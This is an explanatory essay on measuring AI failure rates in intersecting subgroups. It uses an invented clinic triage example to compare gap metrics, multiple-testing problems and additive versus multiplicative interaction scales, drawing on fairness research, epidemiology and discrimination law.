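# Choosing the scale and statistics for detecting AI failures concentrated in intersecting subgroups

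## Failures that concentrate in combinations of traits

An AI system that rarely fails overall can still fail often for people or inputs that combine several traits. Evaluators who look for such failures borrow heavily from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, where researchers have long disagreed about how to measure the joint effect of two causes. Evaluators also draw on research on machine learning fairness and on general statistical tools for testing many hypotheses at once.

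In an invented example, a clinic uses an AI system to sort patient messages, and the system sometimes misses an urgent one, leaving it in the routine queue. It misses 2% of urgent messages typed by first-language English speakers, 4% of those typed by second-language speakers, 5% of those dictated by first-language speakers and transcribed by software, and 9% of those dictated by second-language speakers and transcribed the same way.

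Each of these percentages is a failure rate, the share of cases on which the system fails (epidemiologists call it risk). A subgroup is a set of people or inputs that share one or more stated traits. A cell is a subgroup that has a fixed value for every trait under study, so two yes-or-no traits make four non-overlapping cells. The evaluator compares the other cells with a reference group, which here is the 2% cell, with neither trait. The failure rate in the 9% cell is 7 percentage points higher than in the reference group.

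In the calculations, each trait is a label on a case, whether it belongs to a person (writing in a second language) or to an input (voice transcription). That difference may matter a great deal to a lawyer or an engineer.

Both kinds of trait affect real systems. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) gave 34 open-weight language models English writing requests at different levels of fluency and found that the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers. On the input side, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on medical triage. GPT-4o, by then an old model, was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the clinicians, but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the patient's wording was more colourful.

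The closest real counterpart to the clinic involves combinations of a person's language and the script of their message. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models sorted 3,153 messages about pregnancy and newborn care that users had sent to an Indian health charity over WhatsApp. The stronger models scored 1 to 8 points lower, on average, on messages in Latin letters than on messages in the language's own script. For Nepali, the drop often exceeded 15 points and went as high as 24. An evaluator who knew only the average drop would have badly underestimated it for Nepali speakers.

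### How an average can hide a bad cell

Suppose the clinic's evaluator checks 10,000 urgent messages, split across the four cells as shown in the middle column below. The last column describes a second invented system, with equal numbers in every cell.

| Urgent messages | Missed by the clinic's system | Missed by the second system |
|---|---|---|
| First-language, typed | 140 of 7,000 (2%) | 0 of 2,500 (0%) |
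| Second-language, typed | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 250 of 2,500 (10%) |
| First-language, voice | 40 of 800 (5%) | 250 of 2,500 (10%) |
| Second-language, voice | 18 of 200 (9%) | 0 of 2,500 (0%) |
| All first-language | 180 of 7,800 (2.3%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
| All second-language | 98 of 2,200 (4.5%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
| All typed | 220 of 9,000 (2.4%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
| All voice | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
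| All messages | 278 of 10,000 (2.8%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |

The clinic's system misses 2.8% overall, 4.5% for second-language writers and 5.8% for voice messages. None of these rates reveals the 9% miss rate for voice messages from second-language speakers, because a single-trait rate is an average across subgroups, weighted by their size, and four in five voice messages come from first-language speakers.

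The second system is worse in this respect because every single-trait rate is exactly 5%, so an evaluator who checks language and input method separately finds no gap. Yet two cells fail 10% of the time and the other two never fail. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a more extreme example, a classifier that assigns a positive label to Black men and white women and to nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, men and women get the label at the same 50% rate, as do Black and white people. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party, and found milder versions of it when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

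Checking the cells protects against this, since equal rates in every cell guarantee equal rates for each trait alone, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes. The rates for each trait can be equal even when the rates in the cells differ. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of traits, and each cell holds fewer cases, as *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes.

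*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) shows the same dilution in commercial models. Wong described one set of symptoms (constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea) and varied only the patient's stated age and gender, with 30 trials per combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 97% of the 25-year-old men to the emergency room but only 7% of the 25-year-old women. At 38 and 65, it sent everyone. Pooling the three ages gives rates of 99% for men and 69% for women, a gap of 30 points, although the gap was 90 points at age 25 and zero at the other two ages. Wong tested only one symptom profile and had no clinicians' verdicts for comparison, so the results show unequal treatment but not which referrals were mistakes.

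### From employment law to AI evaluation

Concern about combinations of traits predates AI evaluation and began in law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, introduced intersectionality, the idea that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can suffer harms that an analysis of each group separately will miss. Crenshaw argued that American courts understood race discrimination through the experience of Black men and sex discrimination through that of white women, so they protected Black women only where Black women's experience matched that of one group or the other.

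The first case in the article is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. Five Black women sued over a "last hired, first fired" layoff policy at a car plant in St. Louis. In 1976 the trial court ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women for years, although those women were white. The court also feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". That phrase also fairly describes the problem facing anyone who tests hundreds of subgroups.

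According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970 and 155 Black women by late 1973. Layoffs in January 1974 cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job. The appeals court did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning, but it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back.

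In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's cases, the courts would not let the plaintiff, a Black woman, represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove discrimination in promotion from statistics on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting two of them to supervisor would have brought the company up to the expected figure, and the court declined to infer anything from numbers that small.

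Quantitative researchers took up intersectionality late. Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, dated the first quantitative paper to 2001 and found 707 by May 2020, a large share of them on health. Many applied the idea loosely. About a quarter of the applied papers never defined intersectionality, and of the 617 with clear combinations to estimate, only 58% reported results for all of them. Bauer and colleagues also warn against the common misreading that the theory predicts the worst outcome wherever the most disadvantages meet. In their account, the theory is a reason to examine the combinations but does not predict the results.

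Machine-learning researchers took up Crenshaw's idea in the late 2010s. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite as an early example the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, which found that software for classifying gender from faces was least accurate for Black women. In later work on language models, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before factual questions. Across three models, accuracy dropped most when the user was both a non-native speaker and less educated. Accuracy would also drop most for this group if the two traits had separate effects that added up, so the result doesn't show whether the combination had an additional effect.

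More recent tests vary the combination of traits. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), adding "White" to test items about gender lowered one Claude 3.5 accuracy score by 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. A test of gender alone would have produced a single score, which would not have shown this difference.

### Chance, and how statistics deals with it

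An evaluator sees only the failures in a sample and must estimate the true failure rate from them. Suppose the clinic's system misses 9% of all urgent voice messages from second-language writers. Samples of 200 such messages will contain 18 misses on average, but one sample might contain 12 and another 23, and about 19 samples in 20 will contain between 10 and 26. This variation is called sampling error. Its effect on the estimated rate shrinks as samples grow, so the smallest cells give the least reliable rates.

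A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty sampling scatter adds to a measured rate. The evaluator calculates this range from the sample, using a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 18 misses in 200 messages, one common method gives 5.8% to 13.8%. The true failure rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no failures. In Wong's experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent none of 30 young women to the emergency room, and the interval still extended to 11.4%.

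To test whether a difference could be due to chance, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, normally that there is no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In Wong's data for age 38, GPT-5.4-mini referred 28 of 30 men and 22 of 30 women, which gives a p-value of 0.08. If stated gender had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. People often misread this as an 8% chance that gender has no effect. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 (the 5% level), and by that rule this 20-point gap does not count as a finding.

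The model may still treat men and women of 38 differently. Wong acknowledges that 30 trials per condition may be too few to detect smaller disparities. Power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, depends on the size of the effect and the number of cases, so it can be poor in small cells. With the message counts in the table, a standard test comparing the 9% cell with the 5% cell would detect the difference only a little more than half the time, so finding no difference would be weak evidence of safety.

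Running many tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the clinic's messages had a third yes-or-no trait, such as whether they arrived at night, each trait could be present, absent or ignored. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible descriptions, or 26 subgroups after dropping the one that ignores all three traits. Suppose the system treats all of them identically. Each test at the 5% level then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and if the 26 tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. Real subgroups share messages, so their tests are not independent and the true figure is lower, though still well above 5%.

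### What to measure, and how to control error

The rest of the work depends on two choices. The first is what quantity to measure, and on what scale. The 9% rate might matter because it is too high for any group of patients, or because it is 7 points above the reference group's rate. Or the evaluator might suspect an interaction, meaning that the combination's rate differs from what the two traits predict separately. The result then depends on how the prediction combines the traits' effects. Second-language writing adds 2 points to the base rate of 2%, and voice transcription adds 3, so addition predicts 7% and the observed 9% is worse than expected. But second-language writing also doubles the base rate, and voice transcription multiplies it by 2.5, so multiplication predicts 10% and the observed 9% is slightly better than expected.

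Many audits of language models never make this choice explicitly. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found that such audits commonly report a combination as a special problem if it fares worse than each of its traits alone. A rate of 7% in the clinic's fourth cell would meet that standard even if the traits' effects simply added together. To test the criterion, they built 150 datasets in which each trait had its own effect but no pair interacted. With the usual kind of significance test, the criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups in each dataset, all of them falsely.

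The other choice is how to control error over many subgroups. Even with a sound baseline, 738 tests at the 5% level would produce about 37 false alarms on average if no interactions existed. The evaluator also has to limit which subgroups are considered because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, anyone free to define groups after the fact can pick out exactly the cases a system got wrong and accuse it of failing that group every time. Within the chosen set, the evaluator can demand stronger evidence from each test. That reduces false alarms but also power, and the clinic's cell of 200 messages already had little better than an even chance of detection.

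## Deciding whether to look for a high failure rate, a gap or an interaction

Audits often use a single word, such as "bias", for a high failure rate, a gap and an interaction, but a subgroup can have any one of these problems without the other two.

### Rate, gap and interaction

Suppose the clinic sets three limits before testing: a miss rate of at most 8%, a gap of at most 3 points from the reference group, and an interaction of at most 1 point, measured against the sum of the traits' separate effects. The table applies these limits to second-language voice messages in four more invented systems.

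| System | Neither trait | Second language only | Voice only | Both | Rate over 8%? | Gap over 3 points? | Over 1 point worse than the sum predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | Yes | No (0) | No (12% predicted) |
| B | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | No | Yes (5) | No (6% predicted) |
| C | 4% | 2% | 2% | 4% | No | No (0) | Yes (0% predicted) |
| D | 2% | 8% | 9% | 12% | Yes | Yes (10) | No (15% predicted) |

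System A has no gap between groups, but its miss rate is too high for anyone to use it. System B has a 5-point gap but no interaction, because the gap equals the 2 points for language plus the 3 for voice. In System C, either trait alone halves the miss rate, but patients with both traits have the same rate as the reference group, which is a 4-point interaction. System D has a high miss rate and a large gap, but an audit that looked only for harmful interactions would pass it, because the rate for patients with both traits is 3 points lower than adding the separate effects predicts.

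The clinic can use the failure rate to decide whether to let the system route these messages without a nurse reading them first, and it needs no comparison group to do so. The gap matters to a regulator or court that wants to know whether the system treats groups unequally, and to a developer deciding whom to help first. Interaction is mostly useful for diagnosis and repair. In the original clinic, better transcription of first-language speech could remove the 3 points that voice adds for those speakers and still leave second-language speakers with 2 extra points, perhaps because the software garbles accented speech.

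Health researchers can measure the gap and the interaction together. *Intersectional equity in health care* uses a method by Jackson that splits up the joint disparity, the difference between the group with both disadvantages and the group with neither. The effect of each disadvantage on its own is a referent disparity, and what remains after subtracting both is the excess intersectional disparity. The clinic's joint disparity of 7 points consists of 2 for language, 3 for voice and an excess of 2.

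In real data, the joint disparity can be positive while the excess is negative. *When social identities intersect* applied this decomposition to stunting (low height for age) among children in India. On its relative-risk scale, the joint disparity between Muslim children from Scheduled Castes and Hindu children from the forward castes was 0.17. Religion alone accounted for 0.16 and caste alone for 0.17, so the excess was −0.16. Children with both disadvantages had a clearly higher risk of stunting than the reference group, but hardly a higher risk than children with only one.

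The group with the largest interaction can also differ from the group with the highest rate, so the choice of measure can change which group an official addresses first. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* examined census records for 10.7 million people and found that 22.1% of indigenous men with a disability lacked social security, 0.6 percentage points more than the sum of the separate penalties predicted. For indigenous women with a disability, the rate was lower (19.8%) but the interaction was larger (1.6 points).

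### Three common subgroup metrics

Fairness researchers have proposed many metrics for intersecting subgroups, and nearly all the common ones measure gaps. The simplest is the worst-to-best ratio, which divides the highest subgroup rate by the lowest. For the clinic it is 9% ÷ 2%, or 4.5. Some versions use the inverse, or 1 minus the inverse. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out that the evaluator has to measure every subgroup to find the extremes, and that many subgroups have little data.

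Differential fairness comes from Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. They started from the 80% rule, an American guideline that treats a selection process as suspect if a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable outcome is less than 80% of an advantaged group's. Their version covers every pair of cells and every outcome. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for any outcome *y* and any two cells *i* and *j*,

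e^(−ε) ≤ P(*y* | *i*) / P(*y* | *j*) ≤ e^ε.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so zero means equal rates and the 80% rule corresponds to about 0.22. The clinic's urgent messages have two outcomes, caught and missed. The catch rates run from 91% to 98%, a log ratio of 0.07, so an evaluator who applied the 80% rule to catches alone would have found no problem. The miss rates run from 2% to 9%, a log ratio of 1.50, and ε is the larger of the two values.

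Foulds and colleagues also proved that a bound on the ratios between cells holds for groups defined by any subset of the same traits. In their example of university admissions, ε is 1.51 for combinations of gender and race, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. An evaluator who has bounded the ratios between cells therefore need not check the broader groups separately.

Subgroup unfairness, a measure from Kearns and colleagues' work on fairness gerrymandering, is the absolute difference between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. The system's score is the largest value across subgroups. This measure gives an odd ranking when applied to the clinic's misses.

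| Urgent messages | Share of messages | Miss rate | Distance from the 2.78% average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language, typed | 70% | 2% | 0.78 points | 0.55 |
| Second-language, typed | 20% | 4% | 1.22 points | 0.24 |
| First-language, voice | 8% | 5% | 2.22 points | 0.18 |
| Second-language, voice | 2% | 9% | 6.22 points | 0.12 |

The cell with the worst miss rate gets the lowest score. The best-served patients get the highest score because there are many of them and the metric counts distance in either direction.

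Foulds and colleagues object to weighting a subgroup's score by its share of the population, because this can hide poor treatment of small groups. In their toy example, a majority group has an 80% chance of a favourable outcome and a minority has 10%. If the minority is half the population, its weighted score is 0.175. If it is 2% of the population, the score falls to 0.014, though its members are treated no better. Kearns and colleagues chose the weight because it lets them guarantee that a score from a sample will be close to the true one. Foulds and colleagues accept that someone who cares about total welfare might also want it, but they argue that it conflicts with intersectionality's concern for minorities. That objection seems decisive for an evaluator looking for failures in rare combinations of attributes.

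*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) deals with small samples differently. It compares each subgroup with everyone outside it and uses a confidence interval to count only the part of the gap that sampling noise cannot explain. This method also measures gaps. System A would get a perfect result on every metric described here, and System B would not, although System B's traits do not interact.

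### From many gaps to one score

Four cells give six pairwise gaps and ten cells give 45, so evaluators often reduce them to one number. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, split this into three steps. The starting point is a base metric, such as the miss rate in each subgroup. The evaluator then:

1. compares the subgroups, either by taking every pair or by setting each subgroup against the average, and either by subtraction or by division;
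2. weights the gaps, if at all, by sample size (to reduce noise), by its inverse (to protect small groups), or by how many traits separate a pair;
3. aggregates the gaps, for instance by taking the largest, adding them up, or counting the share that exceed a threshold.

The whole recipe is called a meta-metric, a term from earlier work by Lum and colleagues. Most researchers use the worst gap, often without giving a reason. Noise in small cells tends to push a worst-case score upwards. Every recipe gives its best score when the rates are equal, but recipes differ in how they score unequal rates.

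The choice of gap statistic can change which model a buyer would consider fairest. Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard classifiers on the Adult dataset, a common benchmark for predicting income from census records. They compared the true positive rate, the share of real positives that a model identifies, across ten subgroups defined by sex and race. A support vector classifier with a radial basis function kernel was the fairest of the seven when judged by the largest gap between any two subgroups, but the most biased when judged by the share of pairs with a gap above 0.2. A decision tree did poorly on the largest gap but was the fairest model on the share of pairs above 0.2.

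A smaller example shows how such a reversal happens. Suppose system A misses 2%, 5%, 8% and 11% of urgent messages in four cells, and system B misses 2%, 2%, 2% and 14%. The largest gap between cells is 9 points in A and 12 in B, so A looks fairer by that measure. But all six pairs of cells in A differ by more than 2 points, compared with three of six in B, so B looks fairer when we count those pairs.

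Different recipes tend to disagree more as the number of subgroups grows. Monnier and colleagues scored 1,000 random sets of rates with different recipes and measured the correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means the same order. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.87 with four subgroups, and between 0.49 and 0.79 with eight.

They advise evaluators to decide which pattern of disparity is worst in their setting and pick the score that penalises it. They suggest using the share of subgroup pairs with a large gap for wrongful imprisonment, and the sum of all pairwise gaps for broad income inequality. This is sensible for automated comparisons, where a single number may be unavoidable. The imprisonment suggestion is less convincing, because one badly treated subgroup among ten affects only 9 of the 45 pairs, and the score stays at 20% however badly that subgroup is treated.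 When a person makes the decision, the table of cell rates is more informative than any of these scores.

### Do subgroup metrics detect interaction?

Most of these metrics use the cells' rates but ignore which traits each cell has, so they cannot measure interaction. If the clinic's first-language and second-language rates were swapped, the rates would be 4% with neither trait, 2% for second language, 9% for voice and 5% for both. The worst-to-best ratio and ε would stay at 4.5 and 1.50, but the interaction would change from 2 points worse than addition predicts to 2 points better.

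Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested the matter by simulation. They define three quantities for two yes-or-no traits, gender and race. The gender effect is the difference in approval rates between women and men, averaged over race. The race effect is the same difference between Black and white applicants, averaged over gender. The interaction is the additive kind, the joint cell's rate minus the two single-trait cells' rates plus the reference cell's rate. From these they build four definitions:

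- Single-axis discrimination has one non-zero trait effect and no interaction.
- Multiple discrimination has two non-zero trait effects and no interaction.
- Intersectional discrimination has an interaction, while both trait effects are zero.
- Compounded discrimination has an interaction and two non-zero trait effects.

They then simulated loan decisions in five datasets of 10,000 applicants each, one without bias and one for each definition. They assigned gender and race by independent coin flips. Each applicant also had an education level, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration, and the simulation approved the loan if a score calculated from these passed a threshold. Three coefficients shifted the threshold according to gender, race and their combination.

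| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender and race together | Total shift in the joint cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera scored the decisions with four metrics: a worst-to-best ratio, subgroup unfairness, and two log-ratio measures called slift (every pair of subgroups) and elift (each subgroup against the whole population). They rescaled each metric so that its lowest score across the datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. All four were near zero without bias. Among the biased datasets, scores were lowest for single-axis bias and rose through intersectional, multiple and compounded bias. In separate runs, scores rose steadily as the researchers strengthened either the two trait effects or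 the interaction alone.

Finally, they trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on three quarters of each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions for the rest. Some metrics were above zero even for the unbiased data, and most scores for the multiple and compounded data were higher than before training. Kanubala and Valera concluded that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias than to interaction, and often fail to detect purely intersectional discrimination. Rahul and colleagues cite the paper for the first conclusion.

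The experiment does not establish that much, partly because the intersectional dataset does not meet the paper's own definition. Suppose approval is 50% in three cells and 70% in the joint cell. If the cells are of equal size, women's average is 60% and men's is 50%, a gender effect of 10 points. The race effect is also 10 points, so under the paper's equations this is compounded discrimination. When the traits are independent and each splits the population in half, both trait effects can be zero only if the joint cell has the same rate as the reference cell, as in System C. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes a lender that disadvantages only Black women. The dataset does fit the definition if each trait's effect is measured only among people without the other trait, as in Jackson's referent disparities, and this is probably what Kanubala and Valera intended.

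The multiple dataset is meant to have no interaction, but it may have one in approval rates, because its coefficients add up inside the threshold rule and the rates need not. For example, on a logistic curve, which the paper offers as one form of its general model, coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90 raise a 50% approval rate to 70% and 71% respectively. Adding the two increases gives 91%, but the curve gives 85% for both coefficients together, an interaction of −6 percentage points. The interaction in the actual simulation may well be smaller, because the threshold rule scales the coefficients down.

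Kanubala and Valera also did not match the sizes of the effects. The compounded dataset has by far the largest shift in the joint cell, so its top score is expected. The order of the multiple and intersectional datasets is harder to explain. If approval rates moved in proportion to the listed coefficients, the intersectional dataset would score higher on all four metrics, because its joint cell moves by 2.00 rather than 1.75 and its other cells do not move. The reported order must come from something else in the simulation. Gender and race can also act through education, income and the loan terms, and the article does not list those coefficients. The order could also be due to chance, because each dataset was drawn only once. The raw scores might settle the question, but the rescaling hides them. Rescaling also weakens the result for unbiased data, because the lowest-scoring dataset is automatically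 set to zero.

The paper's runs in which the interaction grows show that the metrics respond to it, but two separate effects can produce the same score without any interaction. An evaluator who wants to know whether traits interact has to calculate the interaction itself.

### Does intersectionality require interaction?

Kanubala and Valera wanted to separate the two because they hold that intersectionality means the effects are not additive. Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Kanubala and Valera also argue from law that a person can bring a complaint about each of two effects that merely add, but neither complaint may succeed if the harm exists only in the combination. They cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, where they say age and sexual orientation together produced discrimination that neither would have caused alone.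 The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* faced the same difficulty.

Some health researchers also object to additive models. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* draws on work by Bowleg and Bauer to criticise regressions that add the average effect of being a woman to that of being racialised and treat the total as the experience of racialised women. This is a good argument against assuming additivity, but not against using the sum as a baseline and checking whether the data depart from it.

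In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) criticizes a different habit, that of calling an algorithm intersectionally fair once some statistic is equal across subgroups. Kong starts from the *Gender Shades* audit of three commercial face classifiers. Error rates were 20.8–34.7% for Black women, 0.7–12.0% for Black men, 1.7–7.1% for white women and at most 0.3% for white men. These ranges show an additive interaction in all three products. Even if one product had the highest error rates for both Black men and white women, the sum of the separate effects would predict at most 19.1% for Black women, which is below the lowest rate observed for them.

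Kong raises three objections to equalising such rates. First, intersectionality concerns how racism and sexism operate together, for instance through who builds the datasets and who gets hired to work on them, while parity deals only with combinations of labels. Second, there is no natural point at which to stop adding subgroups. Thirty yes-or-no traits define more than a billion, most with hardly anyone in them, and any shorter list could be called arbitrary. Third, some groups are left out because nobody recorded them. Kong's example is airport body scanners, which operators must set to "male" or "female", so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for nonbinary travellers.

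Third, Kong argues that equal distribution is not always fair. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy department that has long excluded Black women, admitting a third of each group brings in 10 white men and 1 Black woman, so the imbalance continues. Kong calls removing statistical bias "weak" fairness and uses "strong" fairness only for systems that actively work against oppression.

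The point about unrecorded groups is serious for any evaluator, because no statistic can recover a trait missing from the data. The admissions example applies less well to failure rates. A department might have reason to offer places on a course more often to an excluded group, but nobody benefits from a missed urgent message. Kong calls equal error rates a "band-aid" that leaves the underlying system intact. That may be true, but patients would still be better off with equal error rates, so the criticism is a reason to investigate the causes of gaps as well as measure them.

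A more practical weakness of requiring non-additivity is that two separate burdens can harm someone badly without interacting. Not everyone in the field excludes this case from intersectionality. *Disparities in fruit and vegetable intake* lists three patterns that health researchers look for in disadvantaged intersectional groups. One social position may account for the whole outcome, two may add up to a double disadvantage, or their combined effect may be more or less than the sum.

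Conversely, an interaction need not be harmful. When Rahul and colleagues had 13 open language models fill in questionnaires about invented people, a typical model gave queer transgender people 0.28 fewer points on a 21-point anxiety scale than adding the two labels' separate effects would predict. They warn that their method does not measure harm and that a subgroup it doesn't flag may still be harmed. For example, if the clinic's smallest cell had a miss rate of 7%, exactly what addition predicts, it would show no interaction, but the system would still miss 14 of the cell's 200 urgent messages, compared with 4 at the reference group's rate.

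## Calculating interaction on the difference, ratio and odds scales

Measures of interaction differ in how they predict the combination's failure rate from the rates in the other three cells. Here p00 is the failure rate with neither trait, p10 and p01 are the rates with one trait each, and p11 is the rate with both. In the clinic, p00 is 0.02, p10 is 0.04 (second language only), p01 is 0.05 (voice only) and p11 is 0.09.

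### Six measures for the same four rates

The first row of the table gives the additive interaction in symbols. RR is the rate ratio, a cell's failure rate divided by p00, so the clinic's rate ratios are 2 for language, 2.5 for voice and 4.5 for both. OR is the odds ratio, the same ratio calculated with odds, which are failures divided by successes. A 2% failure rate means odds of 2 to 98. The clinic's odds ratios are 2.04, 2.58 and 4.85.

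| Measure | Formula | Clinic | Value if there is no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive interaction | p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Rate-ratio interaction | RR11 / (RR10 × RR01) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Odds-ratio interaction | OR11 / (OR10 × OR01) | 0.92 | 1 |
| Relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) | RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Attributable proportion | RERI / RR11 | 22% | 0 |
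| Synergy index | (RR11 − 1) / [(RR10 − 1) + (RR01 − 1)] | 1.4 | 1 |

Misses are rare in the clinic, so the odds of a miss nearly equal the miss rate, and the two multiplicative measures are close. Both are below 1, so the intersecting subgroup has a slightly lower miss rate than you would get by multiplying the two separate effects.

The last three measures all test for additive interaction. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol) recommends them for studies that report only ratios, because readers can't calculate the rates from ratios alone. RERI is the additive interaction divided by p00, so the clinic's RERI of 1.0 means that the 2 extra points equal the reference group's miss rate. The attributable proportion is 22%, because the clinic's smallest cell has 18 misses in 200 messages, and 4 of those 18 are beyond the 14 that addition predicts. The synergy index divides the 7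 points that the two traits add when combined by the total of 5 points that they add separately.

RERI gives the direction of an additive interaction but doesn't reliably measure its size, as VanderWeele and Knol warn, because it depends on the reference group's rate. Suppose an update cuts every miss rate in the clinic by 1 percentage point, to 1%, 3%, 4% and 8%. The additive interaction is still 2 percentage points, but RERI doubles to 2.0. An evaluator comparing RERI across versions would think the interaction had got worse.

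Traits that lower the failure rate cause a different problem. If the separate effects add up to a negative number, the meaning of the synergy index reverses, and VanderWeele and Knol suggest recoding such a trait so that its absence counts as the trait. Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, insist on recoding for RERI as well. Their example of two drugs that each cut a risk by 75% shows that adding effects can predict an impossible relative risk, in this case −0.5. But requiring recoding for RERI seems too strict, since RERI is the additive interaction divided by a positive number and so always has the same sign. Recoding also needs care, because doing it to one trait changes the reference group and reverses the sign of the additive interaction.

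### Why the sign depends on the scale

Let *a* and *b* be the amounts that each trait adds to the failure rate on its own. Addition predicts a rate of p00 + *a* + *b* for the combination. Multiplication predicts p00 × RR10 × RR01, which is

(p00 + *a*)(p00 + *b*) / p00 = p00 + *a* + *b* + *ab*/p00.

The two predictions therefore differ by *ab*/p00. In the clinic, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.03, so the difference is 0.0006 / 0.02, or 3 percentage points. The observed miss rate of 9% lies between the predictions of 7% and 10%, where the two scales disagree about whether the result is better or worse than predicted. They would agree that a rate below 7% was better and a rate above 10% was worse. *Interaction in Theory and in Practice* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023) plots this range of disagreement for two harmful traits.

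The same equation implies that two traits that each change the failure rate must interact on at least one of the scales. If neither *a* nor *b* is zero, then *ab*/p00 is not zero, so the two predictions differ and the observed rate can match at most one of them. With a rate of exactly 7%, the clinic would have no additive interaction but a rate-ratio interaction of 0.70, while with exactly 10% it would have no rate-ratio interaction but an additive interaction of 3 points. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that a claim of interaction on some unspecified scale is uninteresting, because it means only that both traits have some effect.

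If one trait has no effect on its own, *ab*/p00 is zero and the predictions are the same, so the scales agree on whether an interaction exists and on its direction.

### Crossover interaction

A crossover interaction exists on every scale that keeps rates in the same order, including the logarithmic and odds scales. In System C from the earlier table, writing in a second language lowers the miss rate from 4% to 2% for typed messages and raises it from 2% to 4% for voice messages. With no interaction, the trait would change the rate by the same amount in both groups on the chosen scale. That is impossible here because the rate still falls in one group and rises in the other on any of these scales.

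*Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) defines an interaction as removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. The clinic's interaction is removable. If the evaluator takes the fifth root of each miss rate and adds the effects, the predicted miss rate for the combination is 8.96%, almost exactly the observed 9%. But the fifth root of a miss rate is hard to interpret, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against choosing such a scale for the sake of simplicity. They also don't limit the word "interaction" to crossovers, because important removable interactions would then go unnoticed.

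Crossovers are fairly rare. Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a large British study of women, in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with 1.54 times the usual risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight but 0.67 times the risk among obese women. An average over all the women would have described neither group. They advise testing whether an apparent crossover could be due to chance, which matters most when it is based on only a few failures.

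### Counting successes instead of failures

AI evaluators often report accuracy rather than error, which can reverse the conclusion drawn from a ratio measure. The clinic's system catches 98%, 96%, 95% and 91% of urgent messages in the four cells. Multiplying the ratios of these catch rates gives a predicted catch rate of 0.96 × 0.95 / 0.98, or 93.1%, for second-language voice messages. The actual rate is 91%, so the combination does worse than predicted, whereas it did better than predicted when the ratios were calculated from miss rates.

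The table expresses every prediction as a miss rate.

| How the effects combine | Predicted miss rate | Observed 9% is |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ratios of catch rates | 6.9% | Worse than predicted |
| Adding differences, in catches or misses | 7.0% | Worse than predicted |
| Multiplying odds ratios, for catches or misses | 9.7% | Better than predicted |
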